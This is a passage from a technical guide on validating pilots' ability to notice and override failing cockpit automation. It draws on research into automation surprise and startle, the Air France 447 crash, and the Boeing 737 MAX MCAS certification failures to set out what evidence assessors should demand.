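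Psychologists disagree about why operators fail to notice or understand a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's model emphasises complacency, where people come to trust automation too much while it works well and turn their attention elsewhere. Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe sensemaking, in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until something no longer fits. What an applicant should fix depends on the explanation. Alerts and better monitoring habits should help if complacency is the main problem, but crews who watch the automation and misunderstand it need clearer modes and practice with ambiguous situations.

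De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two models using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots and concluded that sensemaking fitted the data better. Of the pilots who described their latest surprise, 59 per cent said it had not changed their trust in the automation. Eighty-nine per cent had noticed the problem themselves, while an alert had warned 7 per cent and a colleague had told 5 per cent. Pilots could name several causes, and they blamed complacency or too much trust for 38 of the 180 surprises.

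The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Complacent pilots may not recognise their own complacency, and pilots who never noticed a mismatch could not report it. The most common explanation, which 63 per cent gave, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable, but some of the systems may really have malfunctioned. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) published a more indirect survey. Its author sorted more than 560 safety records that mentioned automation or complacency, and used them to write questions for 273 airline pilots about routine practices, including how often they deliberately did certain things. An applicant may learn more from questions like these than from asking pilots whether they trust the automation too much.

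The Dutch survey is better evidence of how common surprises are. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimate that each pilot has about three a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one led to damage. At those rates, a company with 5,000 pilots could expect 15,000 surprises a year and up to 1,500 undesired states. Pilots had more surprises if they had less experience, used more complex modes or worked for more than eight hours. Most surprises happen when the crew has time to sort them out, so the low rate of harm doesn't show that crews can handle a surprise at 200 feet.

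### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, describe a reflex, typically within a tenth of a second, in which the eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the arms bend. If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and it lasts until they work out a new explanation. A thunderclap during a storm can startle a pilot without much surprise, and a slow, unexplained turn can cause surprise alone.

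Applicants need to distinguish startle from surprise because the remedies differ. A pilot who is only startled may need a few seconds before doing anything demanding. A surprised pilot needs information, and may use extra time to look for evidence that supports the wrong explanation.

Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether pilots could apply their emergency training when an emergency took an unfamiliar form. The emergencies were a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), 18 active Boeing 747 pilots took part in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared as they had practised them, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared differently. *A narrative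 review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* notes that pilots also took longer to respond to the surprising versions. It adds that startle may have contributed, as the experimenters took no physiological measurements that could rule it out. Even so, the experiment shows that a perfect record in recurrent training, a common kind of evidence, establishes only that pilots can carry out a response, not that they will recognise when to use it.

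Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated surprise more carefully. They briefed 20 airline pilots on stall recovery and then had them practice eight recoveries in a motion simulator. The pilots repeated the last one until they could do it properly, which took two or three attempts on average. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half of them faced the stall without a warning first.

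To create the surprise, the experimenters told the pilots that the next part of the session was about spatial disorientation. They asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While the pilot looked down, a simulated tailwind cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and the trim moved nose-up.

The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had practised it in the same session. Their ratings and physiological measurements confirmed that the set-up had increased surprise and, to a lesser extent, startle. The experimenters also distracted the pilots, so some of the effect may come from looking away at the wrong moment. This hardly weakens the result for certification, because real failures also happen when pilots are looking elsewhere.

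Chen and colleagues got a different result. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a cargo shift. As they flew, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked the autopilot disconnect button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but there was no significant link between surprise and response speed.

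Landman and colleagues checked whether pilots carried out the right procedure, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how fast pilots processed numbers unrelated to the failure. A pilot can sort odd numbers from even ones at full speed while completely misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing. So an applicant should not use a reaction-time test as evidence that surprise is harmless.

### Air France 447

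The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how long a crew can go without understanding a failure. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The BEA, the French accident investigator, reconstructed the sequence, counted here from the autopilot's disconnection:

- **0 seconds.** The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes control within a second or two and soon pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs from 35,000 feet towards 38,000.
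- **46 seconds.** The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds.
- **About 1 minute.** The airspeed readings are valid again.
- **1 minute 37 seconds.** The captain, who had been resting, returns to the cockpit.
- **4 minutes 23 seconds.** The aircraft hits the sea, still stalled. All 228 people on board die.

The startle reflex would have passed within the first seconds, and the original fault within about a minute. In the remaining three and a half minutes, the pilots might have recovered the aircraft, at least early on, by pushing the nose down and keeping it there. The BEA concluded that the crew never formally identified the stall. By the usual test, they detected the fault at once, because they noticed the disconnection and took over, but they did not understand what was happening afterwards.

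The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. Such a warning could pass every audibility test, so the applicant's evidence also has to cover how an alert behaves as the situation gets worse and as the pilot corrects it.

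*Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) reports that Geiselman and colleagues consider sudden disconnection a design flaw because it surprises pilots when they are already busy. Geiselman compares it to a pilot throwing up his hands and blurting "Your Plane!" to the copilot. The early alerts that the FAA recommended for gradual problems would have been little help to the Air France crew, whose airspeed readings failed within seconds. For such sudden failures, the applicant needs to show what the crew sees and hears immediately after the handover.

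Three months before Air France 447, a Turkish Airlines flight crashed on approach to Amsterdam, as Martin, Murray and Bates describe in *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*. A faulty radio altimeter put the autothrottle into the mode that reduces thrust for landing, and the aircraft slowed until the stall warning went off. The first officer applied some thrust, but the autothrottle pulled it back to idle. The captain then took over and left the thrust at idle for 9 seconds, and the aircraft could not recover. Martin and colleagues suggest that startle may have contributed. A misunderstanding of the autothrottle, similar to the mistake that 13 pilots made about the abandoned take-off in Sarter and Woods's study, would also explain the delay.

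Training may shorten these delays. Working for EASA, the Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for pilots to use after a startle or surprise, and gave forty KLM pilots a training session in it. An applicant who relies on a technique like this has to add the time its steps take to the time needed to intervene, and there may not be enough time for those steps close to the ground.

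### Whether more automation makes taking over harder

If automation makes people worse at taking over, an applicant could improve the override by automating less. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that more automation improved routine performance, but people knew less about the situation and did worse when the automation failed. The danger was greatest when the automation went from providing information to choosing what to do, a shift de Boer and Dekker call the critical boundary of action selection.

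By that account, a pilot is reasonably well prepared when an alert points out a steep descent, but less prepared when a system chooses the correction. EASA's Level 2 AI selects and carries out actions under human oversight, so it is on the riskier side of the boundary.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that they did not find this trade-off in complex work settings. They had studied professional operators of simulated nuclear plants, whereas many laboratory experiments use simplified tasks. Professionals have years of training, work in teams and have several sources of information, and any of these might compensate for being less involved. But complex settings vary so much that a real effect is harder to detect, especially in a study with few operators.

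The aviation evidence doesn't settle the central question of whether a cockpit behaves more like the laboratory or the control room. The pilots who missed mode changes were professionals in realistic simulators, so expertise clearly doesn't remove the problem. But those experiments didn't compare the same task at several degrees of automation, so they can't show that more automation caused the misses.

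Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the problems of automation on inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "overautomation". If he was right, a highly automated aircraft with good feedback could be easier to take over than a simpler one with poor displays. The mode studies offer some support, because many of the failures involved displays that pilots misread or ignored. But better feedback doesn't give a pilot more time to act, and it can't help a pilot who has stopped looking at the displays.

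An applicant needs only to compare the proposed design with a less automated version, using the same failures and displays, rather than resolve the general dispute. If pilots take over equally well from both, the objection to more automation is much weaker for that aircraft. Without such a comparison, it is prudent to assume that a system that chooses actions will make taking over harder.

### AI-based systems and explanations

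*Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) separates an old difficulty in understanding systems from a new one that AI may add. Crews can find a system opaque because they rarely see its unusual states, even though an engineer could explain each one. Future systems may also be inherently harder to understand because they are more complex, integrated and autonomous. Training in the known states helps with the old difficulty but can't cover behaviour nobody has listed in advance. Mohrmann wants pilots to learn to make sense of such situations and adapt, as well as follow procedures. He argues from accidents and earlier research and doesn't measure how opaque AI systems are, but his argument is a reason to test them for it.

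Replacing a pilot with AI would also remove a person who might notice the other's confusion. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports that a human copilot could recognise a startled colleague and talk them through it, which may be difficult for an AI copilot. Researchers are examining whether sensors for facial temperature, gaze and speech could help, but the work is at an early stage. In June 2025 EASA said that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone at the controls while the other rests during the cruise is as safe as having two pilots there. It listed automation's inability to check properly on the remaining pilot, including for startle, among the unsolved problems.

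An AI's explanation of its decisions can help the operator only if the operator has time to follow it. Bainbridge argued decades ago that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria that the person can follow, at a speed the person can follow. At 240 words a minute, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds to read. In the 200-foot example, that leaves the pilot 1.1 of the 6.1 available seconds to act.

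A clear explanation can also be wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises research on automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect aid's incorrect advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Experts do this too, and training and instructions have not prevented it. Pilots may find an explanation just as persuasive when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Their ratings of how helpful the explanations are can't reveal this, so some test runs need to include a plausible but false explanation.

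### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor can start with the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard. Under this standard, an automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report when it fails or degrades, warn users who select a potentially unsafe mode, and allow manual override. An applicant can meet each item with a display that pilots overlook, so the assessor should ask for evidence of what people did with the information.

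| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Evidence that is too weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Display of the current mode | During the flight, pilots can say which mode is active, what target it is using and what it will do next | A drawing that shows the mode on the display |
| Automatic mode changes | The share of pilots who notice each change before the aircraft leaves its intended path, and how long they take | Eye-tracking that shows they looked |
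| Values that look alike | Error rates when busy pilots read and enter the values in each display mode | Pilots' opinion that the display is clear |
| Crew monitoring | The share of whole crews in which neither pilot notices the failure | Two individual miss rates multiplied together |
| Noticing an alert | Response times from pilots who do not expect the failure and are busy with another task | A measurement of loudness or brightness |
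| Behaviour of an alert | A record of when it starts, stops and restarts, including with invalid sensor data and during a correct recovery | A test at the moment it first sounds |
| Loss of an alert | Results from the same failure without the alert, showing what else reveals the problem and when | A low calculated probability that the alert will fail |
| Several alerts at once | Pilots pick the right first action with every alert that the failure would set off | A separate test of each alert |
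| Handover | Pilots can describe the aircraft's state and choose a correct action soon after the automation disconnects | Proof that they noticed the disconnection |
| Explanations from an AI system | Pilots act correctly more often with the explanation than without it, and within the time available | Ratings of trust or satisfaction |
| Wrong explanations | The share of pilots who reject a plausible but false explanation | The AI's average accuracy |

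## Checking assumptions about pilot response: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented example of a manufacturer validating a human override and reaching the wrong conclusion. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, although the pilots had switches that could stop it. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to such a fault in a simulator, and the FAA had accepted its safety assessment.

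### What MCAS did

Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, because of the MAX's new engines. In some conditions they pitched the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which urged the FAA to change how it certifies aircraft, describes the original version:

- MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
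- When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose. This is the same surface that the autopilot left out of trim at Nagoya.
- When the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
- Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again 5 seconds after they had finished.

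The 5-second rule makes sense if the nose really is too high, but if the sensor is stuck at a high reading, each correction by the pilot only starts the countdown to the next nose-down command. The trim switches therefore overrode MCAS only until it re-engaged automatically. To prevent it from re-engaging, the crew had to move two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. That also disabled the pilots' trim switches, so they had to trim by hand.

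The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. The *Final Committee Report* from the US House Transportation Committee's investigation notes that the MCAS on a US Air Force tanker relied on two. It cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. It could, and whether that was acceptable depended on how pilots would respond.

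### The assumptions and the test

Boeing classed a false activation in the normal flight envelope as a major failure condition, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A single failure may cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment included four assumptions about pilots:

1. They readily recognise the uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
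2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. They act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. They follow the memorised procedures from their training.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The third assumption closely followed the FAA's flight test guide. Boeing also concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the control column alone. If the nose-down trim continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. A runaway stabiliser is a familiar failure in which the electric motor keeps driving the stabiliser.

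To check its assumptions about pilot response, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing wanted to evaluate their response regardless of what caused the stabiliser to move, so it did not simulate the failed sensor.

In the real aircraft, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots are meant to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing dangerously. The speed and altitude alerts had their own checklists. An airline crew therefore had to decide which of several procedures to follow first, while the pilots in Boeing's simulator had only one problem to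 deal with.

Leaving out the sensor failure made the test easier. Pilots who struggled with it would be unlikely to do better with the real fault, but a good result was only weak evidence that crews would cope. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more authority. Pilots repeated the evaluation in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the classification.

### The pilot who took more than 10 seconds

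In 2012, according to the House Transportation Committee, two Boeing test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a wind-up turn, a turn that grows steadily tighter. One, working with a colleague, reacted in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic". An engineer then asked the pilots whether Boeing could rely on training and class the condition as hazardous, or should assume that some pilots would be too slow and class it as catastrophic.

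Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents. These gave 4 seconds as a typical reaction time and rated the failure in such a turn as hazardous, provided that pilots were trained to recognise it and worked as a team. They rated it as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, because the pilot could then no longer stop the aircraft from overspeeding. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA in certification work handled these documents. The committee found no indication that any of them told the FAA, and no specific rule required them to.

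One of the two pilots was too slow, even though test pilots in a simulator were probably better prepared for a fault than an airline crew on a routine flight. Two pilots in one demanding manoeuvre are too few to establish a failure rate, but the result was at least a reason to test more people. On the response-time curve from the 200-foot example, which also has a median of 4 seconds, about 9 per cent of pilots take longer than 10 seconds. If the fault occurred at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the highest rate allowed for a major condition, it would cause a catastrophe at about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 900 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

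Boeing assumed that crews would respond to a false activation within 4 seconds, the total of the FAA's standard test-flight delays for cruise. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined how the FAA certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to be using instructions for test pilots as a design assumption about airline pilots, even though only the test pilots know exactly which fault is coming.

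### Repeated activation

In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. The House Transportation Committee obtained the emails and minutes that followed, in which Boeing staff came close to describing the accidents before they happened.

One engineer asked what a faulty angle-of-attack reading would do. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight. Another doubted that this was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting then discussed a false high reading. They noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react and that MCAS was small in comparison. They decided that it needed no redesign for this case. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected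 crews to manage with well-understood techniques and procedures.

Participants in the meeting had identified the extra alerts that were missing from the simulator test, but treated them as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later concluded instead that several simultaneous alerts can increase the crew's workload and make the right procedure harder to find.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation "no worse than single". That is true only if pilots trim the aircraft back completely each time, as the third assumption implies, so that every activation starts from the same position. Suppose a pilot removes only four fifths of each nose-down input. After ten inputs, the remainders add up to two full activations. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy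 to move. On the Lion Air accident flight, the inputs came at least once every 18 seconds on average. At that rate, the column would become too heavy for this pilot to move within three minutes.

### Three flights with the same fault

A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, and had landed safely.

| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
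|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| How the crew responded to the trim | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 inputs in about six minutes with the trim switches | Countered two inputs, one of them only partly, then used the cutout switches |
| Result | The crew trimmed by hand and landed | The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died | The aircraft stayed out of trim, and MCAS activated again before the crash. All 157 people on board died |

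The first crew did not perform the runaway stabiliser procedure straight away, although Boeing had assumed pilots would. They countered several trim inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, then turned the electric trim back on. The problem returned almost at once, so he used the switches again. After landing, he told an engineer about a warning light and speed and altitude readings that disagreed. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting the trim problem.

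MCAS was also inactive for almost two minutes while the pilots of flight 610 had the flaps extended. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down inputs resumed. Pilots who knew how MCAS worked might have seen the connection, but the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the crew operations manual. The crew's repeated corrections with the trim switches countered MCAS temporarily but did not end the fault.

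The Ethiopian crew got further. About 3 seconds after the first nose-down input ended, the captain began trimming the nose up, but he countered only part of that input. He then countered all of the second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. With the trim motor disconnected, they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

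The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim switches about 32 seconds before the crash, so the motor must have been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

On that flight, the crew knew about the override and used it. It stopped further MCAS commands but did not undo the earlier ones, and it disabled the electric trim, which would have been the easiest way to undo them. As at Nagoya, the pilots took over an aircraft that was out of trim. A requirement for such a switch must therefore either have the crew bring the aircraft back into trim before they disconnect the motor, or have the switch stop the automation without disabling the pilots' electric trim.

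The US authorities estimated that 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within 10 seconds. If that was right, and crews succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least two out of three crews would fail was about 1 in 3,400. The three flights are not a fair sample, because investigators studied them only as a result of the crashes. Even so, the outcome is a strong reason to doubt the estimate.

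### How much weight to give crew performance

Ethiopia's final report, released in late December 2022, blamed Boeing alone and called the dive "unrecoverable", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB disagreed. It had told the Ethiopian investigators in March 2022 that "appropriate crew management of the event", using the existing procedures, would have let the crew recover. The final report did not include these comments, so the NTSB (2022) took what it called the unusual step of publishing them itself. French investigators joined the criticism in early January 2023.

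Investigators have good reasons to examine what the crew did. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely, even though they had less information about MCAS than the Ethiopian pilots. Investigators who look only at the design can't explain why one crew succeeded or tell other airlines what to teach.

However, the Ethiopian crew had received limited preparation. After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for uncommanded trim. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that these orders covered written instructions but not formal training. Reading about the cutout switches may help a pilot remember them, but it gives no practice in re-trimming before using them, while the column is heavy and the stick shaker is going off.

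The NTSB's two positions are compatible. Its comments concern whether a crew that followed the procedures could have recovered, while its 2019 report concerns whether a manufacturer may assume that crews will follow them. The second question matters more for certification, because the safety case depends on how many crews recover, not just on whether recovery is possible. An applicant can fairly count on training only if pilots will receive it. Boeing's rating of "hazardous" for the 2012 test depended on pilots having been trained to recognise the runaway.

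An applicant also cannot treat compliance with the rules as proof that its assumptions are sound. In early 2019, before the second crash, an FAA office drafted a review of MCAS that the agency never finished. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports that the draft found Boeing had met all certification requirements, but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about pilot reaction time were faulty.

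### The seven recommendations

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. The Indonesian investigators repeated all seven in their final report and added 25 more, according to the NTSB chairman's testimony to the US Senate, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019). The FAA (2021) said it would carry out all the recommendations on the MAX together with the 2020 law described below, but by December 2026 it had done so only in part.

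| The NTSB's recommendation | What has followed |
|---|---|
| Have Boeing reassess the MAX wherever it assumed immediate and correct pilot action, considering every alert that may occur, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary | Boeing revised MCAS. The FAA approved the modified aircraft and new pilot training in November 2020 |
| Require the same of all other US-certified transport airplanes | Congress ordered new safety assessment rules for significant changes to a design. Those rules do not amount to a review of the aircraft already in service |
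| Tell other regulators, and encourage them to do likewise | EASA published its own memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments in 2022 |
| Develop tools and methods for validating assumptions about pilot recognition and response | Industry groups and researchers have published methods. A 2024 study for the FAA still listed the subject as a research gap |
| Build those methods into FAA rules and guidance | The FAA's 2024 guidance requires applicants to verify that crews will recognise a failure and act in time, but leaves the choice of method largely to them |
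| Set design standards for tools that help pilots see which failure matters most | Congress set a general requirement for alerting systems |
| Require such tools on transport aircraft | That requirement covers new type certificates but exempts applications made before 27 December 2020 |

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee criticized even the work on the first recommendation. They concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's recertification tests, which measured in a simulator how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A manufacturer has a strong interest in fast responses, so an assessor should find out who briefed the pilots and what the pilots were told.

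### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions, which GAMA reproduces, address specific failures in the MAX programme.

Boeing had not updated its certification plans when it expanded MCAS in 2016. Section 115 directs the FAA to write rules requiring applicants to assess each significant change to an existing design using realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after later changes, and give the agency the underlying data and assumptions. Such a rule would have made it much harder for Boeing to withhold the 10-second result. Section 128 requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations, so that the results do not depend only on test pilots.

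The law also deals with commercial pressure on training. In 2013, according to the House committee, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to independently review a manufacturer's training proposals for a new transport airplane. Until the FAA has set the training requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates or other financial incentives tied to the amount of training.

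Read literally, the law might never put into effect the duty to show realistic response times. The duty starts when the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of pilot-response assumptions, but the agency has to issue only those it considers necessary for safety.

Since 27 December 2022, new transport airplanes have needed an alerting system that distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. Congress later added a separate timetable for the MAX, which starts when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version. One year after that certification, newly built MAX aircraft must include FAA-approved safety enhancements. Three years after the certification, nobody may fly a MAX without them.

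### Guidance on validating response assumptions

In May 2023, almost four years after the NTSB's recommendations, GAMA wrote that no guidance explained how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about human response. Its working group proposed that industry develop a way to document each assumption, trace it through the programme and test it with representative pilots. The tests would cover a system both alone and with the rest of the flight deck, including parts the manufacturer had not changed. Boeing's simulator test would have failed this requirement because it omitted the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts, which came from outside MCAS.

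Lima, Fernandes and Cardoso Junior (2024) have since proposed a method that responds directly to the NTSB, in *Validating Assumptions About Pilot Recognition*. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a December 2024 guide to predicting crew errors and a December 2025 guide to selecting representative pilots. The guides are industry documents, so an applicant should get the authority's agreement before relying on them.

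The research does not support a table of approved response times. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the literature for the FAA and found that the more specific a result is, such as the number of seconds pilots take to respond to a given situation, the less it applies elsewhere. They recommended that the FAA record its past decisions and the reasons for them, and look into collecting data on pilot performance after approving a design. An applicant can use published times to judge whether an assumption is plausible, but has to test the assumption with its own aircraft's alerts, controls and procedures.

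## Running the trials and reading their results

In a trial of an override, the applicant introduces a failure during what crews expect to be a routine flight and records how many crews save the aircraft. Such trials are slow and expensive, so an applicant should use cheaper methods for everything that doesn't depend on surprise. The methods below come from *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), the FAA's guidance on section 25.1302.

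| Method | What it can show about an override | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an approved design | The disconnect button matches one already in service | Whether it still works well beside new displays and alerts |
| Analysis and drawings | Which failures depend on the crew, and how long the aircraft can wait | Whether people will notice and understand |
| Mock-up | Pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the control | Anything that requires a working system |
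| Bench test | The autopilot releases the controls within the specified time | How the system fits into the whole cockpit |
| Simulator | Whether crews recover from failures too dangerous to create in flight | Any effect of differences between the simulator and the aircraft |
| Flight test | The real motion, forces and handling | Failures that nobody can safely produce in flight |

The FAA considers flight testing the most realistic method, but also the one that gives testers the least control over conditions. In override trials, flight testing is most useful for checking the simulator. A test pilot can reproduce the fault at a safe altitude while engineers compare the aircraft's motion and control forces with the simulator's. If the real control column takes more force to move, the simulator results probably overstate how well pilots can override the system.

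The FAA also distinguishes evaluations from tests. An applicant can run an evaluation alone, on equipment that differs from the final design. A test requires equipment that conforms to the design, and an FAA official attends. According to EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28*, which revised the European guidance on the same requirement, one exercise at the end of the process is generally not enough. EASA wants applicants to start early, repeat assessments as the design changes, and put more effort into items that are novel, complex or closely integrated with other systems. Repeated assessment is a good way to find problems, but only runs on the final design should count towards a failure rate, because a crew's success with an earlier version of a display is weak evidence about the final one.

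### Preparing the trial

The applicant draws the scenarios from the safety assessment by listing every failure condition whose class depends on the crew acting, and sets each in the phase of flight that leaves the least time. Testing twelve such conditions with sixty crews each would take 720 crews, so the applicant can group failures that produce the same cues and need the same action, and run the hardest in each group. Running the easiest would inflate the result, especially if that failure has its own alarm and pilots practise it every year. The FAA warns that a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple, incomplete or unrepresentative.

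The simulator has to reproduce everything the fault would set off, including false readings, vibration and alerts from other systems. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the failed sensor, and so left out much of the confusion it would cause. The crew also has to keep navigating, monitoring and talking to controllers during the trial, as they would in a real failure, or the trial will be easier than a real flight. The FAA lets applicants assume that the alerts for a failure are working when checking crew responses, so the loss of an alert needs separate runs.

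Participants should resemble the pilots who will fly the aircraft. According to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), airline pilots are generally the closest match. GAMA recommends including some with roughly the minimum hours for the type and some with more than 3,000. It would exclude development test pilots who worked on the design or the scenarios, but would let a manufacturer use its own production or customer-support pilots in some cases, normally with the authority's approval. Using company pilots is reasonable for checking whether a label makes sense, but not for measuring responses to an unexpected failure. They are more likely to have heard about the fault, and their employer wants the design to pass.

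GAMA also accepts a confederate, a pilot who knows the script and sits beside a series of participants who do not. This makes runs more consistent, but it measures individuals instead of crews. The confederate can reveal the fault by glancing at the right instrument, and a confederate who never helps removes whatever protection a second pilot provides. An applicant whose safety case relies on two pilots should test real pairs, preferably from the same airline, as GAMA suggests, so that they share procedures.

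If crews aren't trained on the new equipment, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the design or from their ignorance of it. But GAMA warns that training which overemphasises one alert may lead crews to expect that failure. The applicant should also leave a realistic gap between training and the trial, because crews who practise a failure in the morning and meet it in the afternoon will probably do better than airline pilots who last practised it five months ago.

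Finally, the applicant has to set the pass criterion before the first run, including the number of crews, the limit the aircraft must stay within and the reasons for discarding a run. Suppose 3 of 60 crews fail to save the aircraft. With 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate is below about 12 per cent. If the applicant then decides that those three crews were "not typical" and drops them, the upper limit appears to fall to about 5 per cent, because the remaining 57 crews all succeeded. Dropping crews is easy to excuse, since the FAA lists unrealistically hard scenarios and too little training among the possible reasons for errors. The FAA wants applicants to state their objectives and assumptions before the runs, which makes such excuses harder to invent later.

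### Running the trial

The fault should come after a long uneventful period. Attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour, so pilots would be unusually alert if the fault came two minutes into the run. An applicant can save a lot of simulator time by starting each run on the final approach, but the measured response times will be too short. Even in long runs, they will probably be a little too short, because anyone who enters a simulator half expects trouble, whereas an airline pilot may have flown 500 approaches without this fault.

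Testers should not announce the failure. They can truthfully describe the session as an assessment of the cockpit in airline operations, ask pilots to agree to not being told everything in advance, and explain the rest afterwards. Some sessions should include no failure, because pilots from the same airline talk to each other. Observers should watch by video, because a crew that sees an official and two engineers enter the simulator just before the approach will expect something to go wrong.

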